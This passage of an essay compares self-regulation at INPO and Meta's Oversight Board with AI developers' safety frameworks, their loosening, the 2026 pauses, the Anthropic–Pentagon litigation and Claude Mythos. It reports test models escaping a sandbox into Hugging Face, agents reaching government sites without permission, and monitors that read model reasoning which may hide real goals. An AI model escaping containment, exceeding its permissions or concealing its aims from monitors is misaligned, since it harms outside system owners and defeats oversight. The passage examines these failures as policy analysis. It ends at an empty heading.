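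From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly, and INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987. An industry panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The industry had disciplined one of its own members, but only after more than two years and a government shutdown order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies, without such an order, to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems.

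Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that a typical plant went from 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to 91% three decades after the Three Mile Island accident. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, credits self-regulation for these improvements. But his figures only compare earlier and later performance. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

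One rival explanation is that peer pressure among chief executives worked because their companies stood to pay for each other's mistakes. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, makes all reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Devanney, who thinks highly of INPO, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Another explanation is that utilities heeded INPO's criticism because the NRC had the power to close their plants.

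Critics doubted that the NRC was much of a threat to the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. Both the industry's self-policing and the NRC also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had earlier let the owner postpone an inspection.

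The conditions that supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although others said they might. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. But if that culture depended on inspections, its strength is not a good reason to reduce them.

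### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to make the final decision on what its users could post. It then created an Oversight Board of academics, journalists and other public figures, which began hearing appeals in 2020. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the board's rulings on whether to remove or keep a particular post bind Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's rules do not. Meta must answer a recommendation within 60 days.

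The Board hears very few cases. In 2023 it decided a little over 50, while users submitted about 400,000. Its influence therefore depends mostly on its recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025 (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts 74% of its first 317 recommendations in a favourable category, but that category combines changes Meta has made, changes in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says the company "implemented about 75%", which is probably too generous.

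After Brazil's 2022 vote, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026, the Board said that Meta still had no public measures of its effectiveness (Oversight Board, 2026). By then, Meta had wrongly removed an account belonging to the American "No Kings" protest movement before the midterms and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election.

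Meta also controls the Board's money and much of its scope. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's funding in 2026 and might end it after 2028. In May 2026 Meta agreed to a top-up to keep the Board running through 2028, which MediaPost put at $13 million. Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) noted that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back, but it can decline to add more. The Board began its first review of how Meta disables accounts only in late 2025. Meta did not seek the Board's formal advice before announcing in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme.

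This dependence is one explanation for the Board's modest influence. Another is that the Board would struggle even with secure funding, because automated systems make most of Meta's decisions and a few dozen rulings a year can't correct them. The errors of 2026 support the second explanation, since the Board complained that Meta's own safeguards against mistakes hadn't worked. Still, a body with rights to data and binding power over policy could have forced Meta to measure those mistakes years earlier.

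### How far five cases can be trusted

| Outside check | Power to stop | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Only by withholding grants | Forbade some experiments, then relaxed the rules |
| Cambridge city council | Over everyone in the city | Three-month moratorium, then a ban on P4 work |
| US biosecurity board | None, advice only | Delayed two papers for several months |
| FAA | Full | Grounded the MAX only after a second crash |
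| INPO and the NRC | Pressure from INPO, orders from the NRC | Closed Peach Bottom after more than two years |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Over particular posts | Overruled Meta on posts but couldn't change its rules |

The amateurs in Cambridge acted faster than the professionals at the FAA, but the council faced a university that wanted a laboratory, while the FAA would have had to ground a popular aircraft already in service. It is easier to stop something before anyone depends on it. That alone could explain the difference in speed, so the comparison does not establish that independence matters more than expertise.

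The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because disasters attract investigators. Congress produced a long report on the MAX but none on the planes that engineers checked successfully on the FAA's behalf. American airlines went from 2009 to 2018 without an accident that killed a passenger, and Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking throughout. In 2011, seven years before the first MAX crash, *Changing Business as Usual* urged the oil industry to learn from INPO and mentioned aviation's private engineering representatives, a system closely related to Boeing's, as another example of self-policing.

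The same chapter describes a failure that is rarely discussed alongside INPO. Electric utilities persuaded the government to let them manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO, a celebrated example of self-policing. A regulator and shared insurance reinforced self-policing for nuclear plants but not for coal ash, which fits the view that self-policing needs outside backing. But companies also feared a nuclear accident far more than a leaking ash pond, which may also explain the different outcomes.

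A history's conclusion also depends on where it starts and stops. Scheffler points out that accounts of Asilomar usually follow academic scientists and the federal government, and so end with scientists keeping control. If they followed companies in the Boston area instead, they would end with ninety sets of local rules.

Single cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Cambridge shows that strict rules don't always drive an industry away, Peach Bottom shows that an industry will sometimes punish its own members, and the MAX shows that a regulator with the power to stop something dangerous may not use that power in time. None of them shows how often these things happen. To find that out, a researcher would have to list every self-policing scheme from some period, including those that closed without anyone writing about them, before looking at the results.

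## How AI companies have applied their own safety rules

AI is easier to study than those industries in one respect, because twelve developers have published their safety frameworks. Researchers can compare all twelve instead of picking famous cases. Events in 2026 also tested several of the rules.

### Who decides inside each company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each Risk Report and decide on any development or release that depends on it. The company's experts write the report every three to six months. It covers what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft before it goes for approval. If the company concludes that a model its staff are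 already using may pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of these decisions afterwards. Anthropic set up the Trust as a counterweight to investors and designed it to gain the power to choose a majority of the directors. Its members have no financial stake in the company. This counterweight has mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and its directors gained many more investors to satisfy. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy, and the policy gives the Trust no general power to block a release.

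Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already create. This is the marginal-risk standard, and an extra check on it makes sense. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the case depends on that argument heavily enough to require their approval.

Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers of the public version couldn't assess it. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it belongs to a period in which AI has helped double the pace of progress. The research institute GovAI calls this a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reviewers receive the report at about the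 same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will normally arrive after the chief executive has decided.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice or decide without it, but the board may reverse their decision.

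When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its safety committee would remain part of the nonprofit and keep its power to halt releases. Both attorneys general therefore have grounds to object if the company weakens the committee.

Google DeepMind's framework also sets capability thresholds, but since September 2025 it has left decisions to an "appropriate governance function". The previous version named three councils. Outsiders can't tell from the current text who would decide, or whether anybody on the board of Google's parent company could overrule them.

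### What the written rules contain

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked the twelve companies' policies for nine common elements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds in nine policies, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve mention accountability, but METR counted companies that only intended to set up oversight as well as those that already had it.

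*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies on what their policies commit them to. It used 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

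| Company | Overall | Governance | Procedure for go/no-go decisions | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 75% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
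| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 50% or more | 0% | 10% or less |

On governance, companies scored highest for describing how they would make decisions and much lower for giving someone the job of challenging those decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less on having people who can challenge management.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that improving governance is largely a matter of adopting known practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, auditors and board committees. Methods for measuring the risk of a frontier model are harder to copy from others. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify.

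The ranking at the top depends on the weights. If governance didn't count, OpenAI would lead with about 33% and Anthropic would fall to 29%. The study also discloses a conflict of interest, because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. The study graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

Other scorecards reach different results because they grade more than written promises. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Meta wrote more explicit commitments about modeling threats and monitoring released models, but it scores lower when a scorecard also counts things like safety research.

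Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Companies that publish a framework don't always follow it. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

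### Rules that companies loosened

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and several have made them less strict:

| Date | Company | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Short deadlines led to rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and the main danger lay elsewhere |
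| August 2025 | xAI | Outside testing of safeguards became optional | No clear reason |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removed some numerical thresholds and allowed comparisons with rivals' risks to justify a release | No clear reason |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone if it couldn't make a model safe enough | A lone pause could leave less careful companies in front |
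| July 2026 | Anthropic | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

A looser rule may still be better, since tests that staff rush to meet a deadline can miss things. But the company both benefits from the change and judges whether it is an improvement. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It deserves credit for publishing this, and the three-day delay probably made no difference to safety. But part of its remedy was to double the interval between tests, and the inspected factories in Gujarat could not have made such a change for themselves.

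xAI's case looks worse. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version that appeared in August no longer contained them. This sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. The company gave no clear explanation for weakening its rules, so outsiders can't rule it out.

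Before its February 2026 revision, Anthropic's safety rules committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, with an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards. The company now argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the one that stopped will lose its chance to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened. The argument is reasonable for a single company, and the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports it. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

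Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their level of safety before continuing. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the revision was meant to address. That may be the usual situation, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In other circumstances, the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing.

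Both of these promises take effect when a model crosses the "highly capable" threshold, which can also trigger an outside review. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it by as much. That definition may well be right, but Anthropic wrote it, revised it and will decide whether a model meets it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that a policy depends mainly on trust if its author can change it at any time.

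Other companies also tie their rules to what their rivals do. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that is only as dangerous as a competitor's might not reach it. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues worry that such clauses let standards fall across the industry, because each company's rules depend partly on how careful the others are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both points seem correct, which suggests that someone other than the competitors should set the common minimum.

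### Tests that reached other people's computers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, though without escaping, because Anthropic had accidentally given them an internet connection. By late September OpenAI had disclosed more cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission.

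The owners of these systems had not agreed to take part in any safety tests. A check before release would not have protected them, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

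Outsiders also relied heavily on OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August, weeks after disclosing the incident, the company was still promising a technical report.

Incidents in which an agent breaks into somebody else's computers are probably the easiest kind to learn about, because the victim also has evidence and the developer can't count on keeping the matter private. If a model did something similar on the developer's own servers, outsiders might never hear of it, so the number of public incidents is a poor guide to how often such things happen.

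### The pauses of 2026

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

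OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing work. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this text doesn't always reveal a model's real goals.

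On 7 August OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Some Astra research had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. This is the best evidence here that a company's own rule can restrain it, because OpenAI gave its highest danger rating to a product it wanted to sell. But the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it would have slowed down because of the threshold alone.

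In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behavior. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but did not say what the bar was. Politics may have contributed to the decision, since OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint.

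On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration.

By November OpenAI had turned several emergency measures into standing rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules close some of the gap that the summer's incidents exposed. OpenAI still decides when to order a halt,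 although both it and Anthropic have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's main pause was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company's chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). No incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights against theft. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

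Lifland (2026) is less optimistic about the delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, used a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues while pretraining is on hold. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. If developers did this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

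These estimates are highly uncertain and come from the model of one group, which wants a much longer halt. They also measure something that was not Anthropic's main goal. The six weeks could be worthwhile even if they did not delay capabilities at all, provided the company used the time to make its weights much harder to steal. Judging that would require evidence about its security before and after the delay.

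Amodei expects such actions to influence competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI also began using outside evaluators, which fits this account, although governments and the public were pressing for this too. But competitors don't always follow Anthropic's example. xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks in 2025, while Anthropic's stricter policy was still in force.

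No published rule clearly required Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, just as none had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos. In 2026 Anthropic relaxed its promises and then was more cautious than they required. That is an encouraging sign about its current leaders, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what the company will do under different leaders or closer competition.

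### What people outside can check

Anyone can see whether a company published a framework, changed a sentence in it or released a model without a promised document, but finding out what happened inside the company is much harder. Stelling and colleagues note that a careful company with brief documents may score below a careless one with detailed documents, and that only independent auditors could tell the two apart. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether it followed its procedures and don't assess whether its decisions were sound.

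Announced pauses are also a biased sample, because a company has more reason to publicise a delay than to disclose that its safety staff asked for one and were refused. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in court that the committee had twice asked for a delay, but without a full count of such requests, nobody can say whether OpenAI's leaders usually follow or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

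Employees can provide some of the missing evidence about how companies apply their safety rules. Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and it lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. But employees who speak out choose what to tell and may know about only one team. A company could provide better evidence by publishing, after a year's delay, every recommendation to postpone or stop a model and what its executives did in response.

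## Two cases of a company setting the limits: military use of Claude and access to Claude Mythos

Two decisions Anthropic made in 2026 are much better documented than most company decisions. In February it refused to let the US military, a powerful customer, use its model Claude for two purposes, and the dispute went to court, where emails and memos became public. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but let about fifty outside organisations use it.

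### The terms the Pentagon rejected

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the relationship before it broke down. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

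These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The company couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably not have known unless somebody told it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

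Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

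OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a rival, so his judgment is weak evidence by itself. But the deal does show how little one supplier's refusal restricts the military, which lost Claude but could still get a leading model from another company. Whether the refusal protected anyone depends on the terms OpenAI accepted and on who can check that the military follows them.

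### May a supplier limit lawful military use?

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, a company that adds limits beyond the law takes some of that control away from elected government.

The Pentagon also argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier with limits of its own. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, pointed to two episodes. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

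The complaint about the telephone call is the more serious one. Under a flat ban, a commander knows in advance what Claude may not do, but an exception that depends on a call involves a company employee in the decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

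The argument about authority is strongest where the law has already settled the question, and Amodei argued that it has not done so for surveillance. If Congress never considered a practice, "lawful" may only mean that nobody has forbidden it yet, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret the word. A company that refuses in that situation sets a limit that a legislature ought to set. That is a reason for Congress to act, but until it does, there may be no other limit.

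Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor becoming critical to military missions while reserving control over lawful uses (Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026)). Anthropic's lawyer likewise conceded to the appeals court that if Claude didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Both sides therefore agreed that Anthropic could refuse and that the Pentagon could go elsewhere, and the lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a company that refused.

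### The penalty in two courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lin wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* in March that, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

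Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Such laws are meant to keep compromised equipment out of government systems, and officials had never used the label this way. Because challenges under the newer law go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

It won the first round in San Francisco, where Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full rulings went the same two ways:

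| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refusal of a contract term |
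| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Designation stands |

The two courts were interpreting different definitions, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagreed more sharply about why the government had acted. Lin relied on the weakness of the government's case. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the government's claim that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

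Lin also thought it contradictory to call Anthropic a threat a few days after threatening to treat it as essential. That point is weaker than it looks, since a buyer can need a product from a supplier it distrusts. An email from Michael is stronger evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, because they would hardly have been finishing a contract with a company they suspected of it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

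Even so, both courts could be partly right. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached contractors' private business, neither of which had much to do with the safety of military systems. The Washington court was judging something closer to a purchasing decision. It also answered the suggestion that the Pentagon could just stop buying Claude by pointing out that contractors had built Claude into their own work for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over investigating every contractor's use of Claude.

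The judges also disagreed on a technical question. Anthropic showed that it had no way to access a model after delivery. Katsas replied that the company trains each new version, that it might train one to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised, and that the military can't use models "trapped in amber". That fairly describes how AI models improve, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it for operations, so they would have some chance of noticing such a change. Katsas's reasoning also applies to every other AI supplier, since they all retrain their models, and Anthropic differed from them mainly in having said no to the Pentagon.

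Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. Under the majority's rule, a company could still set limits, but it might lose much more than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Few smaller firms could survive a comparable loss.

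On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies can buy Claude and contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

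### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos, and what outsiders could check

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin's first ruling, and said the model was too dangerous for general release. Schneier and Lie summarise the examples the company gave as evidence on Schneier on Security. Mythos had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. It also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

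The remedy was Project Glasswing, which gave the model to Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the security firm CrowdStrike and other suppliers of important software and infrastructure. Anthropic also committed $100 million to help its partners strengthen their systems, according to Just Security.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That is a good result, but severity ratings for confirmed flaws don't show how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist, and Anthropic did not publish that figure. Schneier and Lie point out that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also tend to report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that has already been fixed.

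The missing rate of false alarms matters more for some purposes than others. If most of the reports are wrong, a small team of volunteers maintaining a free program could spend weeks checking them, and an unskilled criminal would struggle to pick out the useful ones. A skilled attacker would be less affected, because an attack that works proves the flaw is real. A high rate of false alarms would therefore make Mythos less useful to defenders without making it safe to release.

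Aisle, a security company, also questioned how much withholding Mythos achieved. It reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If attackers already had much the same ability, withholding Mythos kept less from them than the announcement suggested. But Aisle knew what to look for because Anthropic had already published the examples. Recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it among millions of lines of code, and Aisle's results don't show that the smaller models could have discovered these flaws without that knowledge.

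Some readers of Schneier's blog suspected marketing. One recalled that OpenAI had made a nearly identical claim in 2019 about GPT-2, an early language model that now looks harmless. Anthropic did gain publicity from calling its product too dangerous to sell, but it also gave up months of general sales, so both marketing and caution could have motivated the decision. The decision would be easier to judge if Anthropic had published the false-alarm rate and let an independent group compare Mythos with public models on flaws nobody had yet described.

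### The case for restricting Mythos

In *Claude Mythos*, written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Crespo praises Anthropic for reversing the industry's usual order of releasing a product, watching what happens and then responding. Crespo compares the decision to practice in aviation and nuclear power, where a system must be shown to be safe before wide use. The comparison is slightly too generous to Glasswing, because someone other than the maker must certify an airliner. Crespo does call for compulsory independent validation, which would make the comparison more accurate.

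The practical argument for the restriction is stronger than the analogy. Large suppliers such as Microsoft and Apple can repair software that billions of people use, so giving them the model first protects many more people than giving it to fifty organisations at random. The formal analysis by Landolt and colleagues also supported giving defenders a head start, but a longer one than the roughly two months before Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June. Without the safeguards on the June model, the defenders' head start would have been short.

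Restricted access also depends on keeping other people out. Later in April, reports emerged that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models. This weakens the case for Glasswing but doesn't refute it, because a few intruders are less dangerous than a public release. Adding partners makes a leak more likely. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 partners and about 78% with 150.

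### The complaint that Anthropic chose

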